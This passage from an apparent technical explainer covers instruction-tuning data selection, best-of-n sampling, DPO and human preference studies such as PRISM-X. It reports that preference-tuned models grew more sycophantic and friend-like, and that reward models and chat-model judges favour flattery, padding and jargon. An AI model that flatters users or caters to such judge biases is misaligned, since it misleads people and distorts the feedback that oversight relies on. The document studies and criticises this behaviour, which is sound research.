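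ChatGPT had given most of these 1,000 responses only 3.5 out of 5, so Chen and colleagues' filter would have removed them. The two rules select largely different examples, yet judges preferred both resulting models to the one trained on the full data. So neither score fully measures what makes a response useful for training.

The model trained on long responses wrote answers about three times as long as the full-Alpaca model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the votes. They told the human raters to ignore length, which may be hard to do. They also prevented the competing models from ending an answer before the 150th token. The long-response model still won, but a model forced to continue past its natural ending may only add padding.

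A check with Mistral-7B is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues asked the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs, which brought its average answer to 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the long-response model. Both model judges still preferred the long-response model. Training on long responses therefore seems to have benefits beyond longer answers, such as more detail or better organisation.

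Selecting the longest responses raised Llama-2-7B's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, the opponent in AlpacaEval 2.0, only from 2.74% to 3.16%. Rewriting the same 1,000 responses with GPT-3.5-Turbo contributed more, raising the win rate to 6.00%, although Llama-2-7B's answers became slightly shorter.

### Selection studies from 2025 and 2026

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five scores that favour examples a model finds difficult. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection was often as good or better. To explain this, they grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how closely each selected subset matched the full dataset's mix of clusters. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Taking one example from each cluster did about as well as random selection on these narrow datasets, but it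 beat every other method on small subsets of the much more varied Tülu 3 data.

These tests measured accuracy, so they do not show which subset would win more votes. But they point to a general risk that the highest-scoring examples may all be similar. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) offers a simple remedy, which is to fill half of the training set with top-scoring examples and half with random ones. In three of five instruction-tuning setups, this mix gave better predictions of test responses than top-scoring examples alone.

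Which score works best can also depend on the test. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares Deita with IFD, a score based on how hard a response is for the model to predict from its instruction. With 10% of the data, IFD did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges the responses, and Deita did better on BBH, a set of reasoning problems with known answers. Training on either selection usually beat training on the full dataset.

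*Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Fan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) keeps every example but gives more weight to those whose responses existing chat models assign higher probability. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this raised a Mistral model's win rate by 0.12 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On one of these datasets, OpenHermes, ordinary filters raised the average score on six benchmarks from 61.94 to 64.31 (Deita) and 64.71 (IFD). So filtering can improve accuracy when the original data contain many poor examples.

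Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures and found that the ratio of response length to prompt length best predicted how useful an example was. They measured usefulness mainly by how well the trained model predicted new responses. The scores from a model judge overlapped too much to separate the groups clearly, and each training run used only one random seed. A high ratio also means more response tokens for the same training budget, which may explain much of the benefit. Necula and colleagues warn against using any one measure as a universal filter, because the length ratio undervalues short answers that are correct and useful.

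### Best-of-n sampling

A filter can only choose among responses that already exist. In best-of-n sampling, the model produces new candidates, and the developer can train it on the winners:

1. Draw n responses to a prompt from the current model.
2. Score each response with a reward model.
3. Keep the response with the highest score and discard the rest.
4. Repeat for every prompt in the training set.
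5. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses with SFT.

In the ideal case, simple counting gives the win rate. Suppose a judge compares the best of n responses with one new response from the original model. Together, these make n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the best of them all. The new response is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), so the selected response wins with probability

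n / (n + 1)

For n = 4, this is 4/5, or 80%.

Selection also moves the response distribution away from the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats. It is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its original probability.

To calculate the divergence, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that score lower. The ranks of ordinary responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n responses do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its probability density is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which selection changes a response's probability. With n = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as probable, and one in the middle becomes half as probable. The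 average logarithm of this factor is

ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n. For n = 4, this gives 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats.

| n | Ideal win rate | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |

Going from 1 sample to 4 adds 30 percentage points, while going from 4 to 16 adds only 14 and requires four times as much sampling.

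Both formulas assume that no two responses tie. Models often give the same response more than once, especially to questions with short answers. If a model never varies its answer on 40% of prompts, the win rate on those prompts is 50%, and the overall win rate for n = 4 falls from 80% to 68%. Ties can also reduce the divergence, so developers treat the second formula as an upper bound.

The win-rate formula also assumes that the judge always agrees with the selector, meaning the reward model or other source of the scores. If the judge instead agrees with the selector's ranking on 75% of pairs, regardless of which responses are in the pair, the win rate for n = 4 is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. If the judge's votes are unrelated to the selector's scores, the win rate is 50%. These figures describe the selected responses, which a model fine-tuned on them copies only imperfectly.

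### Preference fine-tuning on pairs

Best-of-n sampling throws away the losing responses, but preference fine-tuning uses them as examples of what to avoid. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

L = −log σ( β · log [p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log [p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

- **p** is the probability that the model in training gives to a response.
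- **p_ref** is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT model from which training starts.
- **The ratio p / p_ref** shows how training has changed a response's probability. A ratio of 2 means that the response has become twice as probable.
- **β** is a positive number that sets how much a change in these ratios counts.
- **σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))** is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between the two terms into a predicted probability that the judge chooses y⁺.

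This is the reward-model loss from earlier, with β · log(p / p_ref) in place of the reward. The chat model therefore serves as its own reward model, but the developer still needs a person or a model to choose the better response in each pair.

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1 but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. With a small β, the model must therefore move further from its starting point before the loss becomes low. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

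Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face, is a well-known early example. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models and a GPT-4 score for every response. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and randomly picked one of the other three as the rejected one. They picked at random, instead of always rejecting the lowest scorer, to make the pairs more varied and more difficult.

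With β = 0.1, Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Meta's Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times larger, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues also trained simpler versions to find out which steps mattered.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on conversations | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| The same, then SFT on the top-scoring responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
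| SFT on conversations, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

Further SFT on the top-scoring responses lowered the results on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The best-of-n formula doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when all candidates come from the model being trained, and other models had written these responses. DPO on the same data raised the MT-Bench score, but its gain on AlpacaEval was smaller than the margin of error. GPT-4 scored the training responses and also judged both tests, so the results show how well the models matched GPT-4's preferences.

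### Which methods maximise the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath compare these training methods using their proof, described earlier, that only a win rate fits preference data. In the proof, they treat any combination of model, opponent and set of prompts as a mixture of single comparisons, so the evaluation has to be an average over those comparisons.

This excludes some common measures, such as how often a model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in a fixed set of pairs, because the model may never produce any of those responses itself.

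SFT on preferred responses raises the win rate but generally does not maximise it. Suppose a model gives response A half the time and response B half the time, and the judge always prefers A. The developer draws pairs of responses from the model and keeps the preferred one from each pair, choosing at random when the two are identical. A quarter of the pairs contain only B, so B makes up 25% of the training set. A model that learns this distribution perfectly will have a 62.5% win rate against the original, counting each tie as half a win. A model that always gave A would reach 75%.

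Zhang and Ranganath give a general formula for this kind of training:

win rate = 0.5 + 2 · Var(average preference)

The average preference of a response is its chance of beating a random response from the original model. Var is the variance of that chance across the model's responses, averaged over prompts. If judges like all of a model's responses equally, the variance is zero and selection cannot help. With a perfectly consistent judge and no ties, the average preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is then 1/12 and the win rate is 2/3, the same as for best-of-n with n = 2. More varied candidates or a stricter filter can raise the win rate.

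A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. Suppose the training pairs contain only responses A and B, and judges prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to a third response, C. A model can achieve a low loss by greatly raising the probability of A relative to B, even if it produces C most of the time. Developers should therefore compare versions of a model by win rate as well as loss.

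Reinforcement learning can target the win rate directly. The model generates responses during training, and each update makes high-scoring ones more likely. In theory, this should beat both DPO and SFT. But in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, reinforcement learning fell well short of its predicted win rate, while SFT came close to its predicted rate. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of training, since replacing the learned reward model with perfect preference probabilities did not help.

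### How the selector's bias reaches the model

How much a higher win rate means depends on the votes behind it. In the rice example, suppose the original model gives the four responses equally often. The table compares two judges, one who ranks responses as the reward model does and one who ranks them by the expert's quality marks.

| Training responses | Average words | Win rate with the first judge | Win rate with the second judge |
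|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 102.5 | 50% | 50% |
| C and D, with scores of at least 7.5 | 160 | 75% | 37.5% |
| D, the top scorer | 200 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

These figures assume that the new model copies its training responses perfectly. The top scorer's 87.5% is higher than the 80% for best-of-4 sampling because D is always among the candidates here, whereas four random draws would sometimes miss it. Stricter selection improves the result with the first judge but worsens it with the second.

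Preference pairs have the same bias. If the developer chooses D and rejects one of the others at random, as in Zephyr's training data, the chosen response is longer in every pair, by 130 words on average. DPO then makes D more probable relative to the shorter responses, and may train the model to write longer answers to other prompts.

Zhang and Ranganath's formula for filtering followed by SFT explains the pattern. For a single prompt, it is

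win rate = 0.5 + Cov(chance of being kept, average preference) / (average chance of being kept)

Cov is the covariance. It is positive if the selector tends to keep responses the judge prefers and negative if it tends to keep ones the judge dislikes. Keeping a smaller share of responses shrinks the denominator, so a strict filter can magnify an error as well as a gain.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that selecting responses by score can introduce a length bias even when the score is meant to measure something else. They trained models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had scored highest using Chen and colleagues' method. Compared with models trained on all of Alpaca, their answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 27% longer for Llama-2-7B, 12% longer for Mistral-7B, and 3% shorter for Llama-2-13B. Training on far fewer examples may also have affected length.

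## Which features of a response raise preference

A model trained on selected responses picks up whatever the judges rewarded. To find out what people reward, researchers can ask them to compare a fine-tuned model with the original, without telling them which is which, and then examine how the answers differ. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X* with 530 people from 52 countries.

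### The PRISM-X experiment

All 530 had taken part in an earlier study, PRISM, in 2023. Its 1,500 participants wrote prompts, rated responses from 21 chat models and described how they wanted an AI to behave. Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to fine-tune two models. In September 2025, the returning participants compared these with two others:

- **The base model** was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as Meta released it.
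- **The pooled model** was the same Llama after DPO on the preferences of all participants together.
- **The personalised model** learned from the same preferences, but its training also linked each one to the person who had expressed it.
- **The prompted model** had no extra training. Its instructions described the participant, either with demographic details alone or with an added profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's 2023 data. Some participants got an 8B Llama and others a 70B one.

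The personalised model has a set of learned numbers for each participant, which act like ten extra tokens in front of the prompt. Its loss is

L = α · (DPO loss with the participant's own numbers) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with a shared set of numbers)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The second term captures what participants have in common, so the model can also answer people whose preferences it has never seen.

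Each participant completed four trials on different subjects: anything they liked, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. The 2023 data did not include wellbeing as a subject. Each trial had three stages:

1. The participant typed one prompt, saw a response from each model and picked a favourite.
2. The participant chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes.
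3. The participant ranked the models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and named the highest weekly price they would pay for each model, up to $10. No real money was at stake.

Kirk and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their positions on the screen. All four models answered the same opening prompt, so a consistent difference in the first votes must come from the responses.

### How strongly people preferred the fine-tuned models

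The table shows how often participants chose each model's first response, and how each model compared with the base model on four measures.

| Model | Share of first choices | Odds ratio, first choice | Odds ratio, ranked best after the chat | Rating (0–100) | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
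| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The odds ratios come from a version of the Bradley–Terry model for four competitors. Each competitor's predicted share of choices is its odds ratio divided by the sum of all four. For the personalised model, this gives 1.46 / (1.46 + 1.31 + 1 + 0.80), or 31.9%, which is almost exactly the observed share.

Every difference from the base model in the table is statistically significant but moderate. The full rankings imply that the personalised model would beat the base model 59% of the time, and the pooled model 58% of the time.

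Personalisation itself added little. The pooled model achieved about three-quarters of the personalised model's advantage in ratings (4.33 of 5.78 points). The difference between the two models was statistically significant in the ratings, borderline for first choices and not significant for the top rank. Based on the rankings, the personalised model has an estimated 51% chance of beating the pooled model in a direct comparison.

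Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, so training on everyone's votes helps most of them. The pooled model may also have learned what people want from the kinds of prompts they write. If participants returned to the subjects they had discussed in 2023, its answers would already suit them fairly well.

Llama was less popular when the prompt described the participant than when it didn't. A larger model didn't help, as participants chose the 70B version's first response less often than the 8B version's. Kirk and colleagues caution that they did not optimise these prompts and that stronger models may use personal information better.

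In 72.3% of cases, the model a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. But the model they spoke to first, or wrote the most to, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. The results therefore describe what people said they preferred, which can differ from how they behaved.

### What the preferred models did differently

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the responses from 1 to 10 on four traits:

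- **Specificity:** concrete content that fits the request, instead of generic remarks.
- **Sycophancy:** excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoidance of disagreement.
- **Relationship-seeking:** behaving like a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences.
- **Opinionatedness:** taking a clear position instead of hedging.

They then estimated how each trait related to participants' ratings, holding the other traits and length constant. The last column of the table is the product of the previous two and roughly indicates how much each trait could contribute to the preference for the fine-tuned models.

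| Trait | Fine-tuned models compared with the other two | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect | About 0 |

The products add up to about 4 points. On average, participants rated the two fine-tuned models about 6.9 points higher than the other two, so the traits could account for a little over half the gap. Specificity contributes the most, although fine-tuning raised it less than it raised sycophancy or relationship-seeking. Much of the preference gain may therefore come from more useful answers, and a smaller part from flattery and friendliness.

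The fine-tuned models also wrote longer first responses, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. They did so even though the 2023 study had instructed its models to stay under 50 words, partly to limit the influence of length on the ratings.

### How much length could explain

Each additional 100 characters in a first response went with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The fine-tuned models' responses were 49 characters longer than the base model's, so length alone predicts an odds ratio of

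1.57^(49/100) ≈ 1.25

The observed ratio for the pooled model was 1.31, compared with the 1.25 predicted from length. Effects on odds multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithms of these ratios are about 0.27 and 0.22. On that scale, length could account for roughly four-fifths of the pooled model's advantage and a little under three-fifths of the personalised model's. The prompted model's responses were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which predicts a ratio of 0.82, close to the observed 0.80.

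Kirk and colleagues' own analysis supports this. When they controlled for response length, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, and the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant. The personalised model kept a significant advantage on all three measures they checked. They take this as a sign that personalisation has benefits beyond length, but the evidence is weak because the two fine-tuned models were so close to begin with.

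These results do not prove that length itself raised preference, because response lengths were not assigned experimentally. Longer responses often contain another fact or suggestion, which participants may have wanted. The figure of 1.57 could also include other strengths of the fine-tuned models. Those models wrote longer answers, so length would predict the choice even if people liked the answers for their content.

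Users also influence the traits of the answers they get, which complicates the analysis. Kirk and colleagues found that when a participant's message was more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic too, so a person who already liked a model may have prompted more flattery from it. The four traits also did not include accuracy. If specific answers were more often correct, the analysis would attribute some of the effect of accuracy to specificity.

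### Simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details, values and wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the participant's real conversations. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the four models.

| Measure | GPT-4o ranks real conversations | GPT-4o holds its own | Participant's own ratings |
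|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Identifies the participant's top-ranked model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The last column compares each participant's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same trial. The two agreed in 68.8% of trials, so a simulator can't be expected to reach 100%. GPT-4o still fell far below 68.8%, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

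GPT-4o could match the group's rankings because its preferences were broadly similar. Longer, more specific and more sycophantic responses were as likely to be ranked first by GPT-4o as by people, although it favored relationship-seeking less when it held its own conversations. To predict an individual's choice, it would also need information about how that person differed from the group. The high correlations are based on only four models, and GPT-4o reversed the order of the top two when it ranked the real conversations.

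The order of the models also heavily influenced GPT-4o's rankings. After its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best in 44.9% of trials and the one in last position best in 7.2%. People ranked each of the four positions best in 23.2% to 28.6% of trials. Shuffling the order spread this bias evenly across the models, so it favored no model on average but still affected individual rankings.

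The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. As the simulated user, GPT-4o often chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. GPT-4o was also more sycophantic than the real participants, scoring 3.41 out of 10 compared with their 1.18. The models' answers to GPT-4o were in turn more sycophantic, specific and opinionated than their answers to people. A developer who tests only with simulated users may therefore measure behaviour that real users would rarely see.

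### Changing one feature at a time

To test what a feature does by itself, a researcher needs two versions of an answer that are otherwise the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to create such pairs for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature and built the pairs in steps:

1. GPT-4o answers the question.
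2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the new version to remove the feature.
4. Judges compare the versions from steps 2 and 3.

Both versions in the final comparison are rewrites, so side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The questions about vagueness required knowledge of language-processing research, so three of the researchers judged those pairs, although they knew what the study was testing.

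Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these votes with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. They also tested the chat models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The table shows how often people and the reward models preferred the version with the added feature.

| Added feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About the same |
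| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Sycophancy | Slightly lower than people | About 50% |

For each feature, 85 to 98 pairs had a clear human majority, so the human percentages have a margin of error of roughly ten points. The differences for length and jargon are larger.

Reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did overall, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Chat models used as judges were clearly biased toward the sycophantic version, preferring it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

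The reward models' training data may explain their tolerance of jargon. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it. Jargon in ordinary responses may come with expertise, which would make it a weak sign of quality. Inserting jargon into a finished answer adds no expertise, but a reward model that has learned the association may still score the answer higher.

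Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the losing response had the unwanted feature. Their average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. The 3.4-point drop for length was well within the margin of error, and disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

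The rewriting isolated features less well than the design suggests. Making an answer vaguer removes information, so vagueness is not purely a surface feature. The appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure as for removing sycophancy, and that prompt does not mention lists. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the structure result would be hard to interpret.

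### Why the two studies differ on length and flattery

Longer responses did better with people in PRISM-X, but people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred the shorter version in about two-thirds of the decided pairs. These results are compatible if people value information and dislike padding. The first responses in PRISM-X averaged only about 300 characters, so an extra sentence could easily add useful information. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the answers with no length limit and then had to lengthen them without changing anything else.

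The two studies also differ on sycophancy, which was associated with higher ratings in PRISM-X, while raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. This may be because praise appeals more to the person who receives it than to someone reading it later. PRISM-X participants judged replies to their own messages, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged replies to opinions that a model had invented, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

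Before these experiments, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Kirk and colleagues describe a cycle in which people reward agreement, training increases it, and the next round of votes comes from conversations with a more agreeable model. Their experiment supports the first two steps, since sycophancy was associated with higher ratings and the fine-tuned models were more sycophantic. It could not test the third step because it did not include a second round of training.

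### A friendly chatbot and a direct one

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, tested tone in a task with a right answer. They asked people in the United States to find an embassy on a map of an invented city. They randomly assigned 312 of them to a friendly or a direct chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1 and using the same route. Another 158 people followed written directions instead.

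People who used the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the conversation than those who used the direct one, with average scores of 101.87 and 95.86 on a scale from 19 to 133. They also found the embassy more often, in about 76% of cases compared with 62%, but the group with written directions had the highest success rate.

Random assignment means the difference between the chatbots probably caused the difference in results, but the chatbots differed in more than tone. The friendly chatbot was instructed to repeat the directions if the user seemed confused and to offer local tips. The direct chatbot was instructed to be curt and not to suggest follow-up questions. The repeated directions could explain the friendly chatbot's higher success rate, and the curtness could explain some of the lower satisfaction with the direct chatbot.

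The written directions had a different advantage, because they included details that both chatbots were to give only on request, such as that the correct church was the tallest one. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of conversation versus text.

Satisfaction was a poor indicator of success. Once Derner and colleagues accounted for the chatbot's style and the person's background, people who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who didn't. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to find the embassy.

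The friendly style made no significant difference to how natural or helpful people found the chatbot, or to whether they would rather have asked a human.

### Reasons inferred from votes

Experiments can test only the features that researchers think to include. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a fuller list in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. (The site's own estimates of the effects of length and formatting belong with the methods for correcting scores.)

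Vodrahalli and colleagues selected 18,319 votes on single-turn conversations in English, leaving out ties. For each vote, they told GPT-4o which response had won and asked for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 different labels, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the votes. A vote could fall into several categories. The table shows the seven most common.

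| Inferred reason | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.22% |
| Thoroughness | 39.16% |
| Accuracy | 28.53% |
| Conciseness | 15.32% |
| Relevance | 15.13% |
| Engagement | 11.15% |
| Innovation | 5.18% |

Reasons for preferring a response varied with the subject. In conversations about computer science, the main reasons were accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and humour was almost never given as a reason. Engagement, originality and humour mattered more in the arts and humanities.

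These reasons came from GPT-4o, not from the voters. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed some of the pairs to 50 other people, who selected GPT-4o's explanation from a list more than 70% of the time. The explanations are therefore plausible, but these people were also guessing why someone else had preferred a response. GPT-4o's instructions asked for "stylistic" reasons, which may have led it to mention accuracy too rarely.

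The 21 categories cover more than 89% of GPT-4o's labels. The paper's summary makes a broader claim than this calculation supports, that the categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. Kirk and colleagues note that the Chatbot Arena data do not reliably identify which votes came from the same person, so the data are a poor basis for measuring how individuals differ.

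The categories were still useful for training. When Vodrahalli and colleagues used DPO to train models on votes that GPT-4o had attributed to conciseness, the models' responses became 60% shorter. Thoroughness was an even more common reason for votes, so the Chatbot Arena data probably contain some votes that favor brevity and others that favor detail.

### What people reward and what models reward

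The most consistent evidence is that people prefer specific answers. Specificity was the strongest predictor of ratings in PRISM-X, and the human judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually rejected vague answers. People also favoured lists and similar structure in answers to short questions, though the doubt about the removal prompt applies to this finding. They probably prefer longer answers when the added length brings useful content, but no experiment here isolated that effect.

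Reward models accepted padding, jargon and vagueness far more often than people did. Chat models used as judges also favoured flattery more than human raters did. Relying on human votes would not keep flattery out, though, because PRISM-X participants rated sycophantic answers higher in their own conversations. The harm from training on such votes may not appear in the ratings.

Whether conciseness, humour and friendliness raise preference depends more on the task and the person. Kirk and colleagues mention an analysis of preference data in which Reddit users preferred informal responses and PRISM participants did not. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests chat models on such differences, separately scoring how well a response matches a user's preferred length, formality and humour. But the scores come from simulated users, and PRISM-X gives reason to doubt that simulated users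 can stand in for particular people.

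## Designing a comparison that can show a gain

A developer who has rewritten a set of training responses can use votes to test whether people prefer the resulting model. The test works only if the models being compared differ in nothing but their training responses, and if there are enough votes to tell a gain from chance. The developer has to make most of the design decisions before anyone votes.

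### The baseline and the training runs

The best baseline is the same base model fine-tuned on the original responses to the same prompts. Both models need the same training settings and, when they answer test prompts, the same temperature, length limit and system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation). If the rewritten responses are longer, the same number of passes through the data uses more training tokens, so a careful developer also trains a baseline on an equal number of tokens.

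The baseline determines what a gain can show. In PRISM-X, the personalised model beat the original Llama, but only a comparison with the pooled model could show that little of this lead came from personalisation.

People should also judge both models in the same period, because their standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes about 1.26 million blind votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena. It covers only models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. That share also rose among voters who could be tracked over time, so changes in who votes don't explain all of the rise. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. A developer who compares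 this autumn's satisfaction scores with last spring's may therefore miss a real gain that a side-by-side vote would probably show.

Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, because a random seed sets details such as the order of the training examples. A win rate from one pair of runs therefore reflects chance in training as well as the difference in data that the developer wants to measure.

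Suppose three pairs of runs, each with a new seed, produce win rates of 58%, 52% and 61% on thousands of prompts. The average is 57% and the standard deviation is 4.6 points. With only three pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

57 ± 4.30 × 4.6 / √3

or about 46% to 68%, so the data might have no benefit at all. Five pairs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to about 51% to 63%. Adding prompts would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from training.

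### Choosing the prompts

The test prompts must not appear in the training data, even in slightly different words, because a model may have memorised the response to a prompt it has seen. They should also resemble what the intended users will ask.

The mix of prompts can differ greatly between public voting sites. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for Chinese users. In a sample of about 2,000 prompts from that site, 68% were requests for information and 8% concerned programs.

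Some prompts also separate models better than others. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70B-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on recommending films. A test of easy requests could hide a large difference in ability, though it might still suit a product that mostly gets easy requests.

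Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner in 79% of these cases, which the researchers see as a sign of arbitrary choices. Some voters may have liked a warmer greeting, but few developers would want such votes to decide a comparison. The data also included 205 versions of a question about how many r's are in "strawberry". An evaluator should remove such repeats or count them as a single prompt.

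### Running the vote

Judges should not know which model wrote which answer, since a model's reputation could influence them. Arena reveals the names only after the vote, and Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but the site, then called LMArena, did not count those votes in its public rankings. In PRISM-X, each model got a new anonymous label in every trial, so participants could not carry an opinion of "Model A" from one subject to the next. Anonymous labels can't hide a distinctive style, though. If the refined model always opens with a friendly remark, a judge who sees 50 pairs will soon recognise it.

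A computer should randomly decide which answer appears on which side, because position can affect which one people choose. Participants in PRISM-X slightly favoured the model in the last position. On FlagEval-Arena, answers labelled B won 44.1% of votes and answers labelled A won 41.0%. These effects are small, but many of the gains developers hope to measure are small too.

**Ties.** The developer should choose a rule for ties before seeing the votes. Suppose the new model wins 50 comparisons, ties 120 and loses 30. Its win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win and 62.5% if ties are excluded. The choice of voting buttons can also change how many ties there are. FlagEval-Arena lets people call an answer "better" or "much better", and ties and "both are bad" together made up 15% of its votes, compared with 36% in a sample from Arena. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mostly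 to the extra buttons, although the two sites also have different audiences. If all these votes count as half a win, a model that wins 60% of decisive votes would have a win rate of 58.5% at the 15% share and 56.4% at the 36% share.

Models sometimes return an error or an empty answer, as happened in about 6.7% of the conversations in PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for these failures in their analysis. A developer also needs a rule for handling them, because dropping the affected conversations could hide a fault in one of the models.

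Judges need instructions that define "better". Chiang and colleagues explain that Arena leaves the definition to its visitors because a consistent grading standard is hard to set for so many people. PRISM-X asked participants separately how much they liked each conversation, how engaging it was and how likely the model was to know their preferences. But in 79.4% of trials, the response that people preferred was also the one that felt most personalised, so separate questions don't guarantee independent answers.

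### Who should judge

The intended users are the right judges of what they prefer, but experts are better judges of whether an answer is correct, especially if they have time to check it.

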